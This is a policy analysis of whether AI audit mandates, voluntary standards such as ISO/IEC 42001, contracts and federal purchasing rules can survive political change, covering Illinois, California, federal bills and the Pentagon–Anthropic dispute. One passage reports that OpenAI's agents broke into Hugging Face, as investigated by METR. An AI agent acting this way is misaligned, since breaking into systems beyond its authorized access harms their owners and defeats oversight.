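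Earlier versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to have their models certified, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how legislators removed it. At first, a developer sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. Legislators weakened this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard counts as evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Removing the protection helped people who might sue, but it also removed most of the demand that would have supported an audit industry.

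From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone offering audits of compliance with California AI law to join a state register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and the agency can remove those who break the rules. An early version of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final version only forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

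AB 1405 gives licensed accountants special treatment. It treats those who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its rules on independence and reports, and complaints against them go to the accountancy board. Accountants are already an organized profession with a state regulator, while the new AI audit firms are less established and less well connected.

The table compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026.

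| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Every year from 2028 | No | Twice a year |
| Who hires the auditor? | The developer | The client | The developer |
| Who licenses it? | Nobody, though it must have shown competence | A state agency | A federal center |
| What may it see? | Whatever is reasonably necessary | Whatever the client allows, but the report must list the gaps | Unredacted documents, staff and records |
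| What follows a bad report? | The attorney general can sue | Nothing automatic | The center can refer the case to the US attorney general |

### The federal proposals

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan called their June draft the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large frontier developers would hire a licensed verification organization twice a year to check their compliance with the act and the adequacy of their safety frameworks. Checking adequacy goes further than the Illinois audit, because the organization could find a framework too weak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, would issue the licenses and could revoke them.

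The draft's three-year ban on state regulation of AI development would probably have suspended the Illinois audits, but the draft would have replaced that one audit a year with two under federal law. Auditors who care mainly about income could therefore support preemption, so safety groups that want to keep state laws can't assume that auditors will help.

Obernolte and Trahan then wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. By November 2026 Trahan was revising it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, her version would leave stricter state laws in force and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Auditors might then have work under both federal and state law, and Congress could not remove the state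 audits simply by passing a weaker federal rule.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

In an accord signed with Trump in September 2026, six technology companies agreed to use an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but it could help audit firms survive until 2028 by giving them customers earlier. Companies used to annual audits may also object less to a law requiring them. However, a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can switch auditors or stop being audited.

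### How big the constituency would be

Nobody yet knows what a frontier audit will cost, but a 2026 investigation offers a clue. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The computing alone would have cost about $400,000 if OpenAI had not provided it free, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigation covered a single incident, and a yearly audit would also need lawyers, engineers and security specialists.

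Assuming eight companies meet the Illinois threshold and each pays $2 million a year for an audit, auditors would earn $16 million a year, or $32 million if Congress required two audits at the same price. At $5 million an audit, the totals would be $40 million and $80 million.

If the audit firms spent 2 percent of the $16 million on lobbying, they would have $320,000 a year. Meta reported about 75 times that amount, $24 million, in federal lobbying in 2024. The wind and solar industry's main trade group spent nearly twelve times the auditors' hypothetical $320,000 in one quarter of 2025 and still lost most of what it was defending. At the highest estimate, $80 million, 2 percent would still be only $1.6 million.

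The firms might fight hard to keep this work, even with limited resources. If three specialists divided the $16 million, each would get more than $5 million, perhaps most of its revenue, and losing it could close the firm. They would also be few enough to organize easily. A large accounting firm has far more political influence, but it would have less reason to use it, because it takes in tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide and losing one or two frontier audits would barely affect its revenue.

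The auditors' main weakness may be their dependence on the same eight companies. State Farm could sue over car safety because carmakers were not its customers. If AI developers come to want repeal, an audit firm that testified against it would be opposing the companies that decide whether to hire it next year. The firm could lobby through a trade association to avoid being singled out, but there are so few auditors that the developers would know who was behind it. Auditors may therefore keep quiet.

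More customers would bring auditors more revenue and make them less dependent on any one client. The trade group TechNet, arguing against SB 813, pointed out that Ohio was considering a similar scheme for verification organizations and that Connecticut had a pilot program. In July 2026 California legislators were also considering two bills that would require annual audits of companion chatbots. Laws like these could give auditors hundreds of smaller clients, none of which could ruin a firm by leaving. But those clients would also be new opponents of audits, and the auditors might come to care more about chatbots than about frontier models.

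Audit fees may also arrive too late to give firms a reason to defend a law. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, and a new president takes office in January 2029. If Congress tried to override the law in 2027, firms would not yet have earned any fees from it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one, which would bring some of the income forward. Legislators could do more by requiring a small first audit within months of a law's passage.

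### What auditors have defended elsewhere

The largest audit mandate in the United States followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The act also required auditors to check listed companies' internal financial controls, which gave audit firms much more work.

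Smaller companies complained about the cost of the controls audit. When Congress considered exempting them permanently in 2009, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, joined investor groups in opposing the exemption. Congress granted it anyway in 2010, and two years later it exempted newly listed companies for up to five years. Larger companies still have to comply. Auditors defended the mandate, as policy feedback theory predicts, but lost the part that covered their smallest and most sympathetic clients.

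The oversight board got less help from them. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in the same budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. The board's chair, Erica Williams, and investor groups such as the Council of Institutional Investors spoke out against the plan. The big audit firms, which the board inspects and fines, appear to have been much quieter. The plan to abolish the board failed because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it didn't belong in a budget bill. In July Williams left at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

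This was a mild test of the firms' loyalty, since companies would have needed audits even without the board. But it suggests that auditors will defend a requirement to hire them more readily than they will defend the body that checks their work. If AI auditors behave the same way, they would fight for the Illinois mandate but might let California weaken its supervision of auditors, except for the rules that keep out new competitors.

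New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but employers can avoid them. Since July 2023, employers in the city that rely on such software to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary. Early in 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Some of the other employers probably didn't use the software, but some may have decided that the law didn't cover them. It applies only where a tool largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

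City officials did little to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Auditors earn little from a mandate that officials don't enforce, so they have little reason to defend it. Frontier developers would find it harder to hide because there are only a handful of them and the Illinois threshold depends on computing power and revenue. But someone still has to check that the audits happen, and only the attorney general can sue a developer under the Illinois law.

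The third case is the EU's AI Act, under which private certification firms known as notified bodies must approve some high-risk systems before sale. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

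Whatever the certification firms said publicly or privately, they did not prevent the delay. They had mixed motives. The delay put off their income from the new rules, but the technical standards were also late, and a firm can't easily certify a product against an unfinished standard. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, developers may also assess their own systems without a notified body. The certifiers therefore had only part of the market at stake, and many already earned a living from certifying other products. Europe's experience gives little support to the idea that certifiers will protect a rule before they earn money from it.

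### Fees or rigor

Critics of audit mandates say that auditors defend their fees and have no particular interest in the quality of audits. An easy audit costs less to perform and annoys nobody, and the auditor can charge almost as much for it. Auditors would also profit from a rule that required more paperwork without improving safety.

Reputation gives auditors some reason to be careful. After Andersen was convicted in 2002 of obstructing the Enron investigation, its clients left and the firm collapsed, though the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. But a reputation for leniency hurts an auditor mainly after a disaster, and until then some clients may prefer a lenient one. Even METR, a nonprofit, depended on OpenAI for the computing it used to investigate OpenAI's agents, and it analyzed the evidence with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This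 doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, but it does show how hard it is to investigate a frontier developer without the developer's help.

The best evidence on remedies comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because they made several changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

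A state could copy much of this. Illinois can already charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its law, so legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, similarly suggests using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. This arrangement would make audits more rigorous, and it would also help the law last, because auditors could lobby against repeal without risking next year's contract.

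Other parts of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to reproduce. An inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the smoke again, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether a developer took a warning sign seriously enough. Random assignment also requires qualified auditors with no ties to the developer, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. A developer that accepted an audit by a firm it chose might oppose a law that assigned it an auditor.

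Legislators could instead look for groups other than the auditors to defend the quality of the reports. Investors rely on company accounts, which helps explain why investor groups defended the accounting board. Insurers and large corporate customers could play that role for AI if they could learn from the reports which developers were careful. For now, Illinois lets developers black out trade secrets and security details before publishing a report, and even the attorney general receives the redacted copy. An insurer can't defend the quality of a report if the parts it needs are missing, so the state would do better to let vetted insurers read the full version under the same confidentiality rules as the auditors.

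## Voluntary standards written into contracts

Auditors can find work even where no law requires audits, because companies also demand audits of one another. These audits often measure a company against a voluntary standard, a published description of good practice that nobody has to follow. Two companies can make the standard binding between themselves by writing it into a contract. The contract stays in force even if a new president withdraws the government's support for the standard.

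Two general AI standards come up most often. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a free guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST does not certify anyone for following it. Two international standards bodies published the other, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It describes what an organization needs to manage AI, such as a risk assessment and regular reviews. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's main annex. Accredited bodies certify organizations against the standard, typically for three years with annual checks.

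### From a published text to a purchase order

Microsoft's rules for its suppliers show how a buyer can press companies to follow a voluntary standard. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), a company that wants to sell Microsoft a chatbot first fills in an online profile and declares that it provides an AI system. It must then attest that it meets Microsoft's AI requirements and get outside confirmation, either by paying an independent assessor or by submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it misses the 90-day deadline, its status turns red, and Microsoft's purchasing tools block new orders that fall under the program.

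A supplier with several large customers has a reason to choose the certificate, because it can use the same document to answer many questionnaires. Once it has the certificate, dropping it becomes expensive. Suppose Microsoft buys $2 million a year from the company under a contract that requires the certificate, which costs $60,000 a year to keep. The company will go on paying for it whatever the president's position on AI safety. Its compliance staff will also want to keep the standard, much as personnel managers once defended affirmative action.

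Microsoft was already running this program before Trump returned to office. Version 10 took effect in September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft’s SSPA Program Update* (2025). Microsoft seems to have widened the AI requirements since then. A summary of version 11 by Drata, which sells compliance software, lists ISO/IEC 42001 only for "sensitive use" of AI, while version 12, from March 2026, requires outside assurance from every supplier of AI systems.

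Microsoft is the clearest published example of a large buyer using either standard this way, but even Microsoft accepts an alternative to the certificate. Most supply contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many other buyers do the same.

### Why revocation leaves the clause in force

A contract binds the parties because they agreed to it and a court will enforce it. A supplier that has promised in a contract to follow NIST's framework must therefore keep following it after the government stops recommending it, as long as both sides can still read the text they agreed on.

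However, if a clause refers to the latest version instead of version 1.0, NIST can change the obligation by editing the document, and NIST answers to the president. The US government has less influence over ISO/IEC 42001 because many countries' standards bodies share control of it. India's standards body has adopted it as a national standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

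Legislators can also void clauses in private contracts. A Colorado law of May 2026 voids terms in AI contracts that make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). But that took a new statute, which is harder to get than a presidential order.

### NIST's framework after the change of government

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 left NIST's framework in place. NIST had published it at Congress's direction, nine months before Biden signed the order. The framework was also consistent with Trump's own record. The law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) points out that he had directed NIST in his first-term orders to lead development of technical AI standards.

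In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST was still revising the text in 2026. The AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 organizations that advises NIST on measurement, dropped "safety" from its name and changed its scope, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. After a September 2026 order, NIST began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications.

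NIST meanwhile kept building on the framework. In December 2025 it drew on the framework for a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity, described in Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. In April 2026 it proposed another guide, this one for operators of critical infrastructure.

In February 2026 ten trade associations, representing carmakers, banks, software companies and telecom companies, among others, asked the commerce secretary to preserve the framework's core structure. In a letter quoted in BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), they called the framework a valuable tool for "companies that have invested heavily in implementing it." Patashnik credits this kind of investment with protecting airline deregulation.

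The letter is weaker evidence of policy feedback than it looks, because business groups wanted the framework before it existed. In an earlier letter about the 2021 budget, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they asked Congress to have NIST start work on one. The administration had also announced only "targeted modifications," so the framework the associations were defending may not have been in much danger.

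The associations were also defending a voluntary framework, and their letter praised it for being voluntary and for its "non-prescriptive approach" (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework*, 2026). One of the ten, TechNet, later argued against California's plan to approve verification organizations. An official who made the framework mandatory could lose many of these allies.

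### Legal rewards for following a standard

A state can give companies another reason to adopt a standard by protecting those that follow it from penalties. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, does this for companies that follow the generative AI supplement to NIST's framework. NIST wrote the supplement under Biden's order, and Republican-led Texas enacted the law five months after Trump revoked that order.

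The Texas reward for following a framework is small. The act mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide. A company that breaks it escapes liability if it finds the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the NIST supplement or another recognized framework. But a company that finds the violation by testing the system escapes liability without following any framework. And the attorney general can't sue a company that fixes the problem within 60 days of being notified. Following a framework therefore matters mainly for violations that a company can't fix, which carry fines of $80,000 to $200,000.

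Colorado's 2024 AI act had promised companies a larger reward for following voluntary standards. It imposed a duty of care on companies that made or used "high-risk" systems, but offered a defense to those that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equivalent. The Justice Department, which joined xAI's lawsuit against the act in April 2026, called the act unduly burdensome, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. In May, before the act had taken effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies had needed for the old law's safe harbor (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

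Companies that had prepared to claim the defense had little reason to regret losing it, because the duty it protected them against no longer existed. A legal reward can get companies to adopt a standard, but it gives them no reason to defend the law that makes the reward valuable. The exception would be a company that could use the same defense in lawsuits it faced under other laws.

### How many companies follow the standards

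Many claims about adoption come from organizations with a commercial interest in it. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) draws on a poll of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, but BSI certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and nobody has checked what the executives said about their companies. The trade associations claimed that companies have invested heavily in NIST's framework but gave no figure.

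A broader survey of 861 users of all kinds of standards found that suppliers' obligations to customers remained a reason to use them, after quality and safety (CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*). This supports the idea that contracts spread standards, but the survey was not about AI, and most respondents were European organizations or small and medium-sized companies.

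ISO's yearly survey of certificates is a better kind of source because its counts come from the bodies that issue them. But even a perfect count would not show how many contracts depend on each certificate, which matters most for durability. A company may use its certificate to satisfy fifty customers or only display it on its website. No such count is possible for NIST's framework, which has no official certificates.

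### Promises with no other party

Frontier developers have also made promises that no contract backs. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect the models' parameters, or weights, from theft. Others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they were keeping these promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they chose not to disclose, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

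In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promises but said they would need regulation to support them (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

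Anthropic had gone further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the pledge on February 24, 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost). By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

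No outsider had a clear right to stop any of this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, but it is hard to accuse a company of deception when it announces a change. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

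### Whether a contract could have saved the pledge

Suppose Anthropic had made the same promise in a contract with a large customer. If it then kept training when it should have paused, the customer could sue, but a court would normally award only what the breach had cost the customer. That might be nothing, since the customer would soon get a better model. The parties could agree in advance on a fixed sum for a breach, though courts may refuse to enforce one far above any likely loss.

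The customer would also need to know that Anthropic had reached the point where it had to pause, and to want it to pause. Customers generally want the newest model, and investors want the company to grow. If Anthropic asked to be released from the promise, most partners would probably agree, perhaps in return for a discount. The contract might have delayed the change or forced Anthropic to explain itself earlier, but probably wouldn't have prevented the change.

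Anthropic's rivals have the strongest interest in enforcing a pause. A mutual promise would also have answered Anthropic's complaint about acting alone. But a deal among competitors to slow their work could violate antitrust law, and each company would have to trust the others' reports about their own models.

### What a contract can and can't carry

The existing standards mostly certify how an organization manages AI rather than how its models behave. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but it still dropped its pledge a year later. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) illustrates the gap with an invented company. About 90 percent of the items checked conformed to the standard, but only 34 percent of those came with strong evidence that the practice behind them was mature. Because the company is fictional, these figures don't show how common the problem is.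 AIUC-1, with its quarterly outside tests, comes closer to checking behavior.

A customer's bargaining power also limits what it can demand in a contract. Microsoft can dictate terms to a small supplier, but a company that provides $20 million of a frontier developer's $20 billion annual revenue, or a thousandth, will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. Cloud companies have more leverage because developers need their computers, though several also invest in those developers or compete with them. Microsoft's supplier rules cover large language models, so they could apply to a frontier developer that sells to Microsoft, but the certificate required would still be about management.

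Contracts work best for safeguards that protect the people who sign them:

| Safeguard | Who might insist on it | Could it travel by contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting security breaches to customers | Customers whose data is at risk | Yes. Microsoft already makes suppliers report data incidents |
| Limits on what an AI agent may do in a customer's systems | Customers | Yes, because customers can monitor their own systems |
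| Outside test results for each new model | Large customers and insurers | Partly, if they have enough bargaining power |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Investors and cloud companies | Partly. Ordinary customers lose little if someone steals the weights |
| Preventing help with biological weapons | Perhaps insurers | Weakly, since most victims would be outside the contract |
| Controls on models used only inside the developer | Almost nobody | Hardly, because these models have no customers |
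| Pausing development | Rivals | Hardly, because of antitrust law and the difficulty of checking |

A standards body could strengthen the middle rows by writing a standard for outside tests of models that buyers could cite by version number, as they now cite ISO/IEC 42001. It could do little for the bottom rows, which depend on buyers caring about harm to people other than their customers or shareholders. Governments are the buyers most likely to care about such harm, but a president can rewrite federal purchasing terms.

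## Government purchasing requirements

The US government spends about $750 billion a year on contracts. A president can use the terms of those contracts to impose AI safeguards on suppliers without a new law from Congress, but the next president can change the terms just as quickly.

### From a memo to a penalty

Purchasing rules for AI usually start with a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo reaches a company in several steps:

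1. Each agency turns the memo into instructions for its own buyers. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) did this for a memo that OMB had issued five months earlier.
2. A contracting officer, the civil servant who can sign for the government, puts the requirement into a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid.
3. The winning company accepts the requirement as a contract clause. Some clauses "flow down," which means the company must put them into its subcontracts too.
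4. The agency may ask for documents, test the product or audit the company's records.
5. A company that breaks the clause can lose the contract, and in serious cases the agency can bar it from future ones.

Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the government, a company that lies about complying with these requirements can owe three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered. The lie must be "material," meaning roughly that it could have affected the government's decision to pay.

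In 2021, for example, the defense contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 out of 110 for following the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. The next year a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142. MORSECORP corrected the figure only after almost a year, when the Justice Department had already subpoenaed it. It settled for $4.6 million in March 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

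People generally have six years to sue over a false claim, so a company that lied under one president can still be sued under the next. But a president who disliked the rule might have the Justice Department ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case.

Contracting officers gain some authority from an AI clause, but they can hardly campaign against the president they work for, and neither could the officials who carried out Biden's AI order. Suppliers that have already paid to comply are freer to defend the clause, as are outside assessors if the clause requires a certificate. Whistleblowers gain only when somebody breaks the clause and lies about it, so few of them know in advance that they have a stake.

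### What Trump kept from Biden's memos

Under Biden, OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024 on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 that September on how they buy it. Trump's OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3, 2025. The new memos kept much of the old policy, although the White House (2025) quoted an official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption.

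| Subject | Biden's memos | Trump's memos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in charge | Agencies appoint chief AI officers and set up governance boards | The same | Kept |
| Public list of AI uses | Agencies update it every year | The same | Kept |
| Risky uses | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI | Merged and renamed |
| Precautions for risky uses | Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and human oversight by December 2024 | The same core list, by April 2026 | Kept, with a later deadline |
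| Discrimination | Agencies look for it and reduce it | No separate duty | Dropped |
| People harmed by a decision | Notice, an appeal and, where practicable, a way to opt out | An appeal | Partly dropped |
| Government data | Suppliers need permission to train commercial models on it | The same | Kept |
| Country of origin | No preference | A preference for American AI | Added |

Suppliers probably had little to do with what survived. M-24-18 had applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks when OMB replaced it, so hardly anyone had signed a contract under it. Congress had required OMB guidance on AI and public lists of agencies' AI uses in laws passed in 2020 and 2022, and Trump had ordered the first lists in 2020. The survival of the chief AI officers is harder to explain this way, since Biden had created the job. But the new administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and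 it needed somebody to take charge of that.

All four memos exempt national security systems, and none is mainly about the dangers of frontier models. They show that a president may keep a predecessor's purchasing rules under new names, but they provide little evidence about whether a president would also keep a rule on frontier safety.

### Rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025, Trump signed an order on AI purchasing called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." That December, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

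The memo, M-26-04, requires terms to this effect in every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. Suppliers must provide their acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its risks, and user guides, and must give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for test results and details of the model's training. Vought tells agencies to label the terms "material to eligibility and payment" to make it easier to cancel a contract. The label could also help a whistleblower suing under the False Claims Act.

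Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so its supporters will have to act to keep it in force even if nobody opposes it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, went further. In its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, GSA told contracting officers to put a new clause in AI contracts. The clause would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, the clause would also have required companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and let GSA test their systems for neutrality.

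GSA weakened its proposed AI contract clause after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version dropped the government's right to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and gave companies a chance to fix a violation before losing a contract. GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it applies to new solicitations from October 19. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers only purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

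The final clause also ties subcontractors' duties to NIST's risk management framework, which gives companies that follow the framework another reason to keep it. But GSA adopted the clause through a "class deviation," which lets it depart from its usual purchasing regulations without completing a formal rule. A later administrator could withdraw the clause without the lengthy process of repealing a rule.

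Suppliers used their influence to narrow the clause. They may become more willing to defend it once they have paid to comply. Lyskawa (2026) writes in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the Defense Department's own guidance on unbiased AI, issued by November 2026, could deter smaller contractors. If so, large contractors would have a reason to favor it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

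A powerful buyer can also demand fewer safeguards. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

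In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

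On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He also said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on March 3, under two laws.

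The courts have split over the two designations. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the one based on a 2010 defense law about sabotage by an adversary. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about supply chain security. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law requires no bad motive, and that it was enough that the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The majority also thought that the department had acted over a contract term,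 not to punish Anthropic's speech.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

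Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration in September as not entirely aligned on Anthropic. But on November 20 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. That argument would justify buying from another supplier, which even the California judge said the department was free to do, but it is a weaker justification for keeping Claude out of other contractors' work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's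 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors and subcontractors that rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption.

A developer that insists on a similar limit could therefore lose private customers as well as the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that developers could not promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation," according to their brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

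Anthropic has had more organized support than Biden's reporting duty did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting it from four technology trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Many of them would object to the government punishing any supplier this way, whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. Their support may help Anthropic in court, but it can't make the Pentagon accept the two limits while other developers agree to supply it without them. A law against the two uses would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it chose.

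Congress has begun to consider a modest law on military AI. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Defense Department's large AI contractors.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates

The Pentagon has been more willing to keep rules that protect its own secrets. For years it let contractors vouch for their own handling of sensitive military information, and many protected it poorly. In 2020, under Trump, it introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would eventually have required an outside assessment of nearly every defense contractor, some 300,000 companies.

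Small contractors complained about the expense. In November 2021 the Biden administration suspended the program and revised it, cutting the security levels from five to three and letting companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. The Pentagon later estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside certificate. The Biden administration finished the main regulation in October 2024, and the Trump administration finished the contract rule in September 2025. The requirements began to appear in contracts that November, with most outside assessments due to start a year later.

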